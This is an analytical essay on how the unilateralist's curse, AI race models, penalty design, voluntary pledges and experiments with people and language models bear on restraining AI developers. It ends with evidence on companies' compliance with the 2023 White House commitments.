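When any one of several actors can take a risky step alone, they take it too often, even if they all mean well, because the actor who overrates the step most decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). For example, many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia, which had virtually no wild ones in the 1850s. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer who wanted something to hunt, imported a dozen or two from England, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

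Developers who connected their AI systems also needed nobody else's consent. If the unilateralist's curse partly explains why isolation failed, a law could help just by moving the decision from individual companies to a group, even before anyone pays a fine.

### How one mistaken actor decides for everyone

In the model, N actors consider the same step. Its true value to the world is V*, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*, so each actor estimates it with an independent random error and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. They all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about whether the step would achieve it.

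Let F(x) be the probability that an actor's error is no larger than x. An actor correctly refuses a harmful step when the error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which has probability F(−V*). If the errors are independent, all N actors refuse with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability P that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose that V* is −1 and that the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The step is then harmful, but an actor who overrates it by more than 1 will go ahead. A single actor makes this mistake 16% of the time. With five actors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58%. It is about 50% with four actors and 93% with fifteen. None of the actors is biased, since each is as likely to underrate the step as to overrate it.

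If the five instead vote, and go ahead only if at least three are in favour, three of them would have to make the same large mistake at once, which happens about 3% of the time. This again assumes independent errors, and also that the five vote according to their own estimates and that the losers accept the result.

Bostrom and colleagues relate this contrast to Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about voting. If people are right more often than not and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their judgements tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows. The highest estimate tends to get further above the truth, and when anyone can act alone, whether someone acts depends on that estimate.

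A group that demands more agreement stops more harmful steps but also misses more good ones. For five actors with independent errors, the figures are:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | Chance that the group misses a good step (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor may go ahead | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) sets out the general problem, which it credits to Sah and Stiglitz. A group can accept a bad proposal or reject a good one, and the best voting rule depends on how harmful each mistake is. A majority rule is sensible when the two mistakes are about equally bad. If a harmful step could be catastrophic and irreversible, a stricter rule may be justified even though it blocks some good steps.

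### Talking, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. But talking takes time, the actors may not know of one another, and the information they need to share may be dangerous, such as a method for making a virus spread through the air. People also often disagree even when they have all the facts.

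An actor can instead correct for the curse privately. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than an item seems worth, because the winner is usually someone who overestimated it. Similarly, an actor can ask what a step is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues work out an example in which true values and errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If the true value is −1, the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead is about 9% under this rule, instead of 50%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations, which require a good guess at how many other actors there are.

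*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts more weight on this remedy. It argues that it is irrational for well-meaning actors to follow only their own impressions. An actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others presumably all had unfavourable impressions. But if everyone held back for this reason, their inaction would no longer reveal what they thought, and each would again have a reason to act. One stable solution is for each actor with a favourable impression to act only some of the time.

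In the post's example, each of fifteen actors forms an impression that is right 75% of the time, and acts on a favourable one about 15% of the time. A harmful step then goes ahead about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their impressions and 2% if they took a majority vote. Rational actors therefore suffer much less from the curse than actors who always follow their impressions, but they still do far better by deciding together.

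The remaining remedy is for actors to let the group or an authority decide, whatever they privately believe. They could obey existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or, if they cannot communicate, act only when they think a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of five actors may decide, the chance of a harmful step falls from 58% to 16%. The rule does not have to be a law. Bostrom and colleagues mention scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for dangerous information, and American microbiologists who paused some genetic research in 1974 until they could agree on guidelines.

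A law on connecting AI systems would work partly by taking the decision away from the most optimistic company. But this works only if everyone complies, which the model assumes. The model explains why a group decides better than its most optimistic member, but not why that member would obey the group.

It also matters who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. This is likely to apply to AI developers, since people who consider advanced AI too dangerous to build are less likely to run companies that build it. A vote among those companies would therefore probably lean towards going ahead. A legislature represents many more of the people affected, though its members usually know less about the technology.

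### When each country decides for itself

Bostrom and colleagues warn that obeying national laws can recreate the curse between countries, because the country that values a step most highly is the most likely to allow it. Suppose three countries each let five actors vote on the harmful step from the earlier example. Each country wrongly permits it about 3% of the time, so the chance that at least one does is about 9%. This assumes that all fifteen voters err independently and that one country's permission is enough to cause the harm.

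If the fifteen had each decided alone, the chance would have been 93%, so national decisions would remove most of the problem. But the chance that at least one country permits the step still rises with the number of countries, reaching 47% with twenty voting in the same way. Real countries also differ in their laws and interests, which the model doesn't include.

An international treaty could replace separate national decisions with a collective one, but it may run into the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues describe joint projects that need everyone's cooperation, so that any one party can spoil them. Their examples are treaties that take effect only once every signatory has ratified them, and vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Armstrong (2012) observes in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that under a unanimity rule the most pessimistic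 actor decides. If countries' errors are independent and five countries must all approve an agreement with a true value of +1, at least one wrongly refuses 58% of the time. With 128 countries, even an agreement worth +2 fails 95% of the time.

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, make decisions by consensus. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. Nearly 100 countries wanted a legally binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference agreed to draw up an instrument within two years but left open whether it would be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution,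 according to a Red Cross statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The model explains only part of this result. The opponents were major military powers, and they may have been protecting their own interests rather than misjudging what was good for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues say the same may be true of some Security Council vetoes. The rule still mattered, because a majority vote would probably have produced a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

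The unilateralist's curse and its reverse, the single-country veto, would both make it harder to restrict AI by treaty. Any country could permit a dangerous system on its own, and under a unanimity rule any country could also block a treaty against it. Countries could avoid the veto by agreeing that the treaty takes effect without the holdouts, but the holdouts would then remain free to permit the system. A national legislature has an easier task because it can pass a law by majority and apply it to companies that opposed it.

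### How well the model fits isolation

The curse fits Austin's rabbits better than it fits AI isolation. A single release spread rabbits across Australia, but when OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web, other companies still had to decide whether to connect their own systems. On its own, the curse would predict one or two reckless developers and several cautious ones. If connecting a system had a true value of −1 and five developers judged it independently, all five would go ahead only about once in 10,000 cases. Yet the leading developers all connected their systems. Either connecting them was less harmful than the example assumes, or the developers shared the same mistake, or they had reasons other than the common good.

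They certainly had other reasons, because connected products earn money. In a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) say that self-interested actors can go wrong in two ways. They may take a step that benefits them and harms everyone else, or they may overestimate their own gain. A vote among them can correct the overestimate but not the conflict of interest, since five companies that would all profit from a harmful step would vote for it. *Democratising AI* (2023) predicts that competition and large financial incentives will lead developers into rash decisions, and suggests democratic checks as a possible safeguard. Such checks would bring in people who don't share the profits.

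Developers' errors were probably correlated too, because they had much the same evidence and watched one another's products. Correlation makes the curse milder but also makes voting less useful. In the example with five actors, if the correlation is 0.5, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 58% to 41%, and the chance that a majority does rises from 3% to 11%. If all five made the same error, both figures would be 16%, so a vote would make no difference.

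In larger groups, correlated errors can make a unanimous mistake far more likely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.5 in the simulation's underlying variables, they were all wrong about 1.5% of the time. Governments' errors could also become correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the possibility that people who consult the same few AI models will come to share those models' mistakes. Agreement between separate legislatures would then be weaker evidence that they are right.

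The unilateralist's curse fits the publication of an AI system's weights much better. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. One developer's decision to publish therefore makes the model available to users everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can then withdraw all the copies or ensure they receive safety updates.

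GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is an early example. OpenAI withheld the largest version because it feared misuse, and released smaller ones in stages. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, then announced that researchers at Brown University had trained their own copy of the largest version and published its weights while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

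Shevlane's dissertation *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based partly on interviews with researchers, reports that the Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 but OpenAI had not given them access. They also thought the research community needed an open version to compare with later models. Their motives were therefore partly public-spirited, as the model assumes, though they also wanted to do their own research. Someone else who had trained a model of the same size decided not to release it after discussing it with other people, and thanked them in a post called *Addendum* for changing the outcome. That discussion worked as Bostrom and colleagues would have hoped, but the Brown release made the capability public anyway. The release probably did little harm, since OpenAI was planning to release the full model within a few months.

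Connecting an AI system could have equally wide effects if the system were dangerous enough. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. If a single connected system could cause a catastrophe, the world's safety would depend on the least cautious developer, even if all the others kept their systems isolated.

### Whether acting alone is usually harmful

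Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already keeps much of the curse under control. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. Markets similarly depend on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He places future AI in all three groups, but expressly excludes the AI of 2016.

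Armstrong's argument helps explain why isolation was fragile. A drug company has to pass trials before selling a new drug, but OpenAI could connect ChatGPT to the web once it had decided the risks were acceptable. A law requiring outside approval would add the kind of later check he has in mind.

Armstrong also notes that a large technology company can give a new product to a great many people at once. If the product is popular but harms a large group, he thinks regulators are unlikely to get rid of it afterwards. This claim supports the usefulness argument and is plausible, though he offers no evidence for it. It suggests that a law has a better chance if it applies before people rely on a product.

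*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, objects that acting alone has usually done more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 is a smaller example. By 2023, people were downloading the dataset that two of the students built for it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

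Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They say it is not at all clear that following their advice would have improved history, and in 2013 they admitted that it seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies were too deferential, and that the curse helped correct this. They suspect that scientists now defer much less, in which case the correction is no longer needed. In 2013 they added that humanity may have been lucky, because the many separate risks taken in science and invention may have amounted to one large gamble that was unwise but turned out well.

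The objection is strongest when other people can reverse a step or ignore it, as they could ignore Galileo's astronomy. It is much weaker for a release that nobody can undo. The post accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, require particular caution.

A law also need not discourage every kind of independent action. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access would presumably have voted against the leak, but the wider public might have voted for it. An AI law could require outside approval for a few dangerous steps and still protect an employee who reveals that their company has broken the rules, even if everyone else there objects.

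## Competition between developers with and without an enforced rule

Competition gives developers a reason to take risks even without the unilateralist's curse. Developers gain by finishing first and can move faster by taking fewer precautions, so each may cut precautions even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. A law can prevent this, but only if a company loses more by breaking it than by obeying it.

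### Why teams in a race cut their precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions), and has a capability c drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race if μ is large, but if μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by skimping on safety.

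A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. This has two effects:

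- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it expects to gain εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. It therefore expects to lose ε/n.

Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

This formula applies when μ is below en. Otherwise the gain never exceeds the loss, and every team chooses s = 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, so no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

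Suppose μ is 2 and enmity, e, is 1. If there are only two teams, both take complete precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 33% with three teams, 50% with four and 60% with five. More teams raise the risk because a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals. Halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk with five teams to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

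A single cautious team does little to reduce the risk of disaster. If four of the five teams stay at a safety level of 0.4 and the fifth chooses complete safety, the fifth wins about 3% of the time instead of 20%. Its expected utility falls from 0.08 to 0.03, while the risk of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%. A company that had kept its AI isolated while its rivals connected theirs would have faced a similar choice, putting itself at a large disadvantage for a small benefit to everyone else.

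Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With μ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leading team cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind.

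### What an enforced minimum changes

Now suppose that a law requires all five teams to choose s = 1, and that they all obey. They have all slowed down equally, so each still wins one time in five. Without the law, each team's expected utility was 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. With it, the figure is 0.20, so all five prefer the law. (The model assigns no cost to finishing later. A company that would lose a year's revenue might be less keen.)

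Yet each team would do better still if it alone could break the law in secret. Starting from s = 1, a team that cuts safety by ε gains ε/2 in expected utility from its better chance of winning and loses ε/5 from the added danger. For small cuts, this is a net gain of about 0.3 per unit of safety dropped, and each further cut adds less. The team does best by secretly cutting to s = 0.7, which gives it a 35% chance of winning and an expected utility of 0.245. The other four teams' expected utility falls to 0.16 each, and the risk of disaster rises to roughly one in ten.

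An expected penalty of more than 0.3 per unit of safety dropped would remove the temptation to cut safety. But if the authority detects and punishes only one breach in ten, the penalty must be above 3 per unit. A team that cut safety from 1 to 0.7 would then face a penalty of more than 0.9, where its own successful AI project is worth 1. Penalties must therefore be very heavy when detection is poor, even for a rule that everyone wants.

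### When breaking a rule pays

A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule when

C < p × F + R

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the authority detects and punishes a breach, F is the penalty, and R is the reputational loss the company expects from a breach. The product p × F is the expected penalty.

A hypothetical company with an annual turnover of €40 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion under a law that caps fines at 3% of turnover. Suppose the law requires tests that delay a new model and cost the company €500 million in profit. If it has a 50% chance of paying the maximum fine for skipping the tests, the expected penalty is €600 million, and it should comply. If the chance is only 25%, the expected penalty is €300 million, and it will comply only if it also expects a breach to do more than €200 million of damage to its reputation.

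If the delay instead costs €2 billion, the fine alone is too small to deter the company, even if detection is certain. The company could pay the full fine and still come out €800 million ahead, unless it loses more than that from damage to its reputation.

An order to withdraw the product can deter a breach when the maximum fine is too small to do so. Suppose the model earns €8 billion a year in profit, and a breach carries a 30% chance of an order that keeps it off the market for a year. The expected loss is €2.4 billion, which exceeds the €2 billion cost of delay. If the model becomes twice as profitable, the delay may cost €4 billion, but the expected loss from the order also doubles, to €4.8 billion. The maximum fine rises only with the company's turnover, and would reach just €2.4 billion even if turnover doubled.

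As AI becomes more valuable, a capped fine can become too small to deter companies. The loss from a withdrawal order grows with the AI's value, because the order takes away the profits that tempted the company to break the rule. But officials may hesitate to withdraw a popular product. If the chance of an order in the example fell from 30% to 20%, the expected loss would fall to €1.6 billion and breaking the rule would be profitable again.

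A company that expects to win a decisive lead within a year may care little about a fine it won't have to pay for three years. An order that takes effect immediately can stop the company before it gains that lead.

Exclusion from future business works similarly to withdrawal. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a matchmaker arranges for AI companies to share computing power and data. The matchmaker charges them a fee that reflects how much each deal speeds up the race, and spends the money on safety research. Two companies that met through the scheme might later deal directly to avoid the fee, so the matchmaker would exclude any company it caught doing this. The threat works if all the deals the company would lose are worth more than the fee it would save.

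That value depends on how much weight the company gives to future profit. If it values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, losing a steady stream of deals costs it nine times their annual value. At 50%, the loss equals one year's deals. Kapelko expects the leading AI companies to weigh future deals heavily because these companies are few and will keep meeting. But a company that thinks the race is nearly over has less reason to protect those relationships, so the threat could fail when it is most needed.

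### When companies hold back without a law

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. Real companies can watch their rivals and change course, which may let them hold back without any law. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when this would happen.

The model has two firms that seek only profit. Each can develop its AI at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutional preparedness, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable AI passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and a wider gap never lowers the risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

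Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability increases, with α larger than β. Racing therefore makes a firm more money but may destroy its business. In the simplest case, pacing means that both firms advance exactly as fast as the safety threshold.

The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would be as costly to the firms as the danger they actually face if both race from the threshold. Two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

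| Effective hazard | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

When the hazard is low, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace. Neither can be held to pacing, because either could do better by racing, whatever its rival did. When the hazard is high, racing stops being sustainable, because the leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. The leader's AI creates the danger, so the leader can remove that danger for as long as it stays ahead.

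In the middle region, the outcome depends on the firms' expectations. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate (a measure of impatience) of 3, firms that start level at the threshold each expect 0.40 for every unit of current profit if both pace, and 0.34 if both race. Both therefore prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.3448 if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up.

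This result suggests that firms may restrain themselves without a law if the danger to their own profits is great enough, which complicates the contrast between voluntary restraint that fails and enforced rules that hold. It also fits the failure of isolation, since early systems seemed harmless, which would have put developers in the region where only racing lasts.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that faster safety research can make restraint more likely, because firms give up less growth by keeping to its pace. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.4 whenever AI is ahead of safety, and α and β are as before. If safety advances at speed 0.5, the firms can sustain only racing. At 0.7 they can sustain either racing or pacing, and at 0.9 only pacing. More patient firms are also at least as likely to hold back as less patient ones.

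There are several reasons not to rely on such restraint. If safety is already far behind, the leading firm in the model races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. The firms also count only their own lost profits, though a disaster could harm the public far more, so they may prefer to race when everyone else would want them to stop. To stop them, a law would need real penalties. In the middle region, it might only need to assure each firm that the other will pace too. Cooperation can even increase danger. Fudenberg and Koh find cases in which both firms would earn more by taking turns to develop riskily than by pacing.

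The model also gives both firms the same correct view of the danger, so it leaves out the unilateralist's curse.

#### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Firms can support pacing with a threat known as a grim trigger. Each paces as long as the other does, and if either breaks away, both race forever. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, but AI companies often develop and use models internally before releasing them.

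Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond. Even if the rival then races too, the firm keeps that lead and the extra profit from it.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing at every lag. If it is between the cutoffs and never reaches the upper one, they can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from the earlier example, this maximum is about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to raise its capability by one. With a hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09, so firms with less to fear from a disaster need to detect cheating much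 sooner.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal work. Amodei's promise to admit such evaluators could therefore help sustain restraint, even without a limit on the pace of development.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Their teams, however, choose only once, so they can use that knowledge to decide how much risk to take but not to punish a rival. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating. A regulator could also inspect each company's precautions without revealing its models' capabilities to rivals, which would help enforce a rule without making the race closer.

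#### How much winning is worth

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could also lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W is the winner's advantage and plays the same role as enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The paper sets a country's safety at 0.85 if it races and 1 under a moratorium.

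If W is close to zero, winning is hardly better than coming second, so a country that races gives up safety for little gain. If its leaders think the winner will dominate the world, W is close to 1 and racing is much more tempting. Leaders' beliefs about the prize may therefore matter as much as their beliefs about the danger.

### Sanctions and pledges in evolutionary models

Some researchers study races with evolutionary models, in which companies copy strategies that have earned others more and occasionally try something new, rather than calculating the best possible choice. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses one to compare general sanctions with voluntary pledges.

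In their model, 100 players meet in pairs and race for a large prize. Playing safe costs money and advances a player at speed 1. In the main examples, playing unsafe costs nothing and advances the player at speed 1.5, but the player may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of that setback determines which of three situations the players are in:

- Above about 78%, players learn to be safe without any rule, and this is also best for them as a group.
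- Between 33% and 78%, they would do better as a group if they were all safe, but they tend to become unsafe.
- Below 33%, they do better as a group if they are all unsafe, because the extra speed is worth more than the risk.

A rule is needed only when the danger is moderate. A sanction that slows down every unsafe player can help then, but if it is easy to impose and effective, it also suppresses risk-taking when the danger is low, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by sanctioning unsafe play only when the danger is moderate, but it may not know how great the danger is until people are already using the technology.

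However, the model's measure of welfare covers only the players. If a setback also harms the public, unsafe development is worth the risk in fewer cases, and a sanction that looks like over-regulation in the model could be justified.

In the alternative tested, players decide whether to pledge to act safely. A pledge takes effect only if both players in a pair make one. Anyone who then breaks it faces a sanction, either from the other player or from an outside institution. Players who refuse to pledge can act unsafely without punishment.

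When the danger was low, most players openly refused to pledge and took risks. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful players pledged, kept their word and punished cheats, but were unsafe with anyone who would not pledge. When the danger was higher, players were mostly safe even without pledging. In the middle range, pledges usually produced less unsafe play than sanctions alone. But if punishing a cheat greatly reduced the punisher's own payoff, some players made pledges and broke them.

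Players join these pledges voluntarily but face a penalty if they then cheat, and Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce such agreements. Despite the paper's title, the pledges therefore differ from the nonbinding commitments that AI companies have made to governments. The result supports letting companies choose whether to accept an enforceable duty, but it does not show that unenforced promises work.

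The result also depends on players being able to protect themselves by acting unsafely when competing with those who will not pledge. That may suit two companies competing for a prize, but it does not protect the public, who cannot avoid the consequences.

All these models also treat the rule as fixed, although companies can lobby to change it. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose studying how companies, users and regulators influence one another.

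### Race experiments with people and language models

People do not always behave as game theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as rival technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

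Unsafe choices also exposed the winner, or both players in a tie, to a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A higher maximum is somewhat like a heavier expected penalty for taking risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

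The game's design may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and one player always chooses Safe. A rival who also always chooses Safe expects 59 points. A rival who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, but runs only a ninth of the maximum risk. That rival expects about 103 points if the maximum is 60%, and about 99 if it is 90%. If a small breach can win the entire race, a penalty proportional to the breach may be far too weak, and a law would need a substantial minimum penalty for any breach.

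The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People also tended to choose Unsafe more often when they were behind, as the paper's title says, but this evidence is weaker because the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han note that they found these patterns after seeing the data and that the patterns do not prove cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment could not show how people would behave without competition.

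The responses to rivals fit Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which a firm's restraint depends on what the other firm does. If people respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, a rule that reliably stops the first such move could prevent many later ones.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game and compared them with the people in the earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model also behaved much more uniformly than the human group.

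Pham and colleagues separately tested whether another model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Describing the same game in different words could also change its choices. A model that plays Safe may therefore be reacting to the wording rather than weighing the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case predicts less safety as the number of teams grows, but the language models showed no consistent trend in further games with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the researchers told it to play an executive who liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading (63%). Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. The findings are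 poor evidence of how companies behave, since a short prompt could reverse the effect of falling behind.

Neither experiment included a regulator who could inspect players and punish them for breaking a rule. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown in future experiments. Researchers could then compare the same race with and without enforcement, and vary the chance of detection separately from the size of the penalty.

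## How developers kept joint promises that no law enforced

A joint promise falls between voluntary isolation and a law, because each company has some reason to expect its rivals to accept the same burden but faces no fine for breaking its word. It risks only its reputation, and only if outsiders notice. Companies should therefore be most likely to keep promises that demand little of them and that outsiders can easily check.

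Since 2023, AI developers have mostly kept the joint promises that demanded little of them. If they had dropped joint promises as completely as they dropped isolation, that would suggest coordination without penalties is too weak to restrain them. Evidence that they kept more demanding promises would cast doubt on the claim that usefulness defeats every restriction.

### The White House commitments of 2023

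In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 companies had kept their promises by the end of 2024. They broke the eight promises into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. One indicator was whether a company limited access to its model weights to staff who needed it. A company got a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the passage described, and none otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled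 the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
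| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have testers attack models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with problems such as climate change, and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

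(The paper gives two averages for the last promise because its text gives Palantir no points and its table gives Palantir full marks.)

The 92% average overstates how well the companies kept their promise to label content, because half of them made no audio or image models and most of those got the points anyway. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the industry group behind a common labelling standard, so they were already helping to organise what they had promised.

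All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company has to describe a product to sell it. All 16 had joined a government-run consortium that counted as a forum for sharing information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk listed in the promise, and only they shared non-public information with the US government. They shared it under August 2024 agreements that gave the government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

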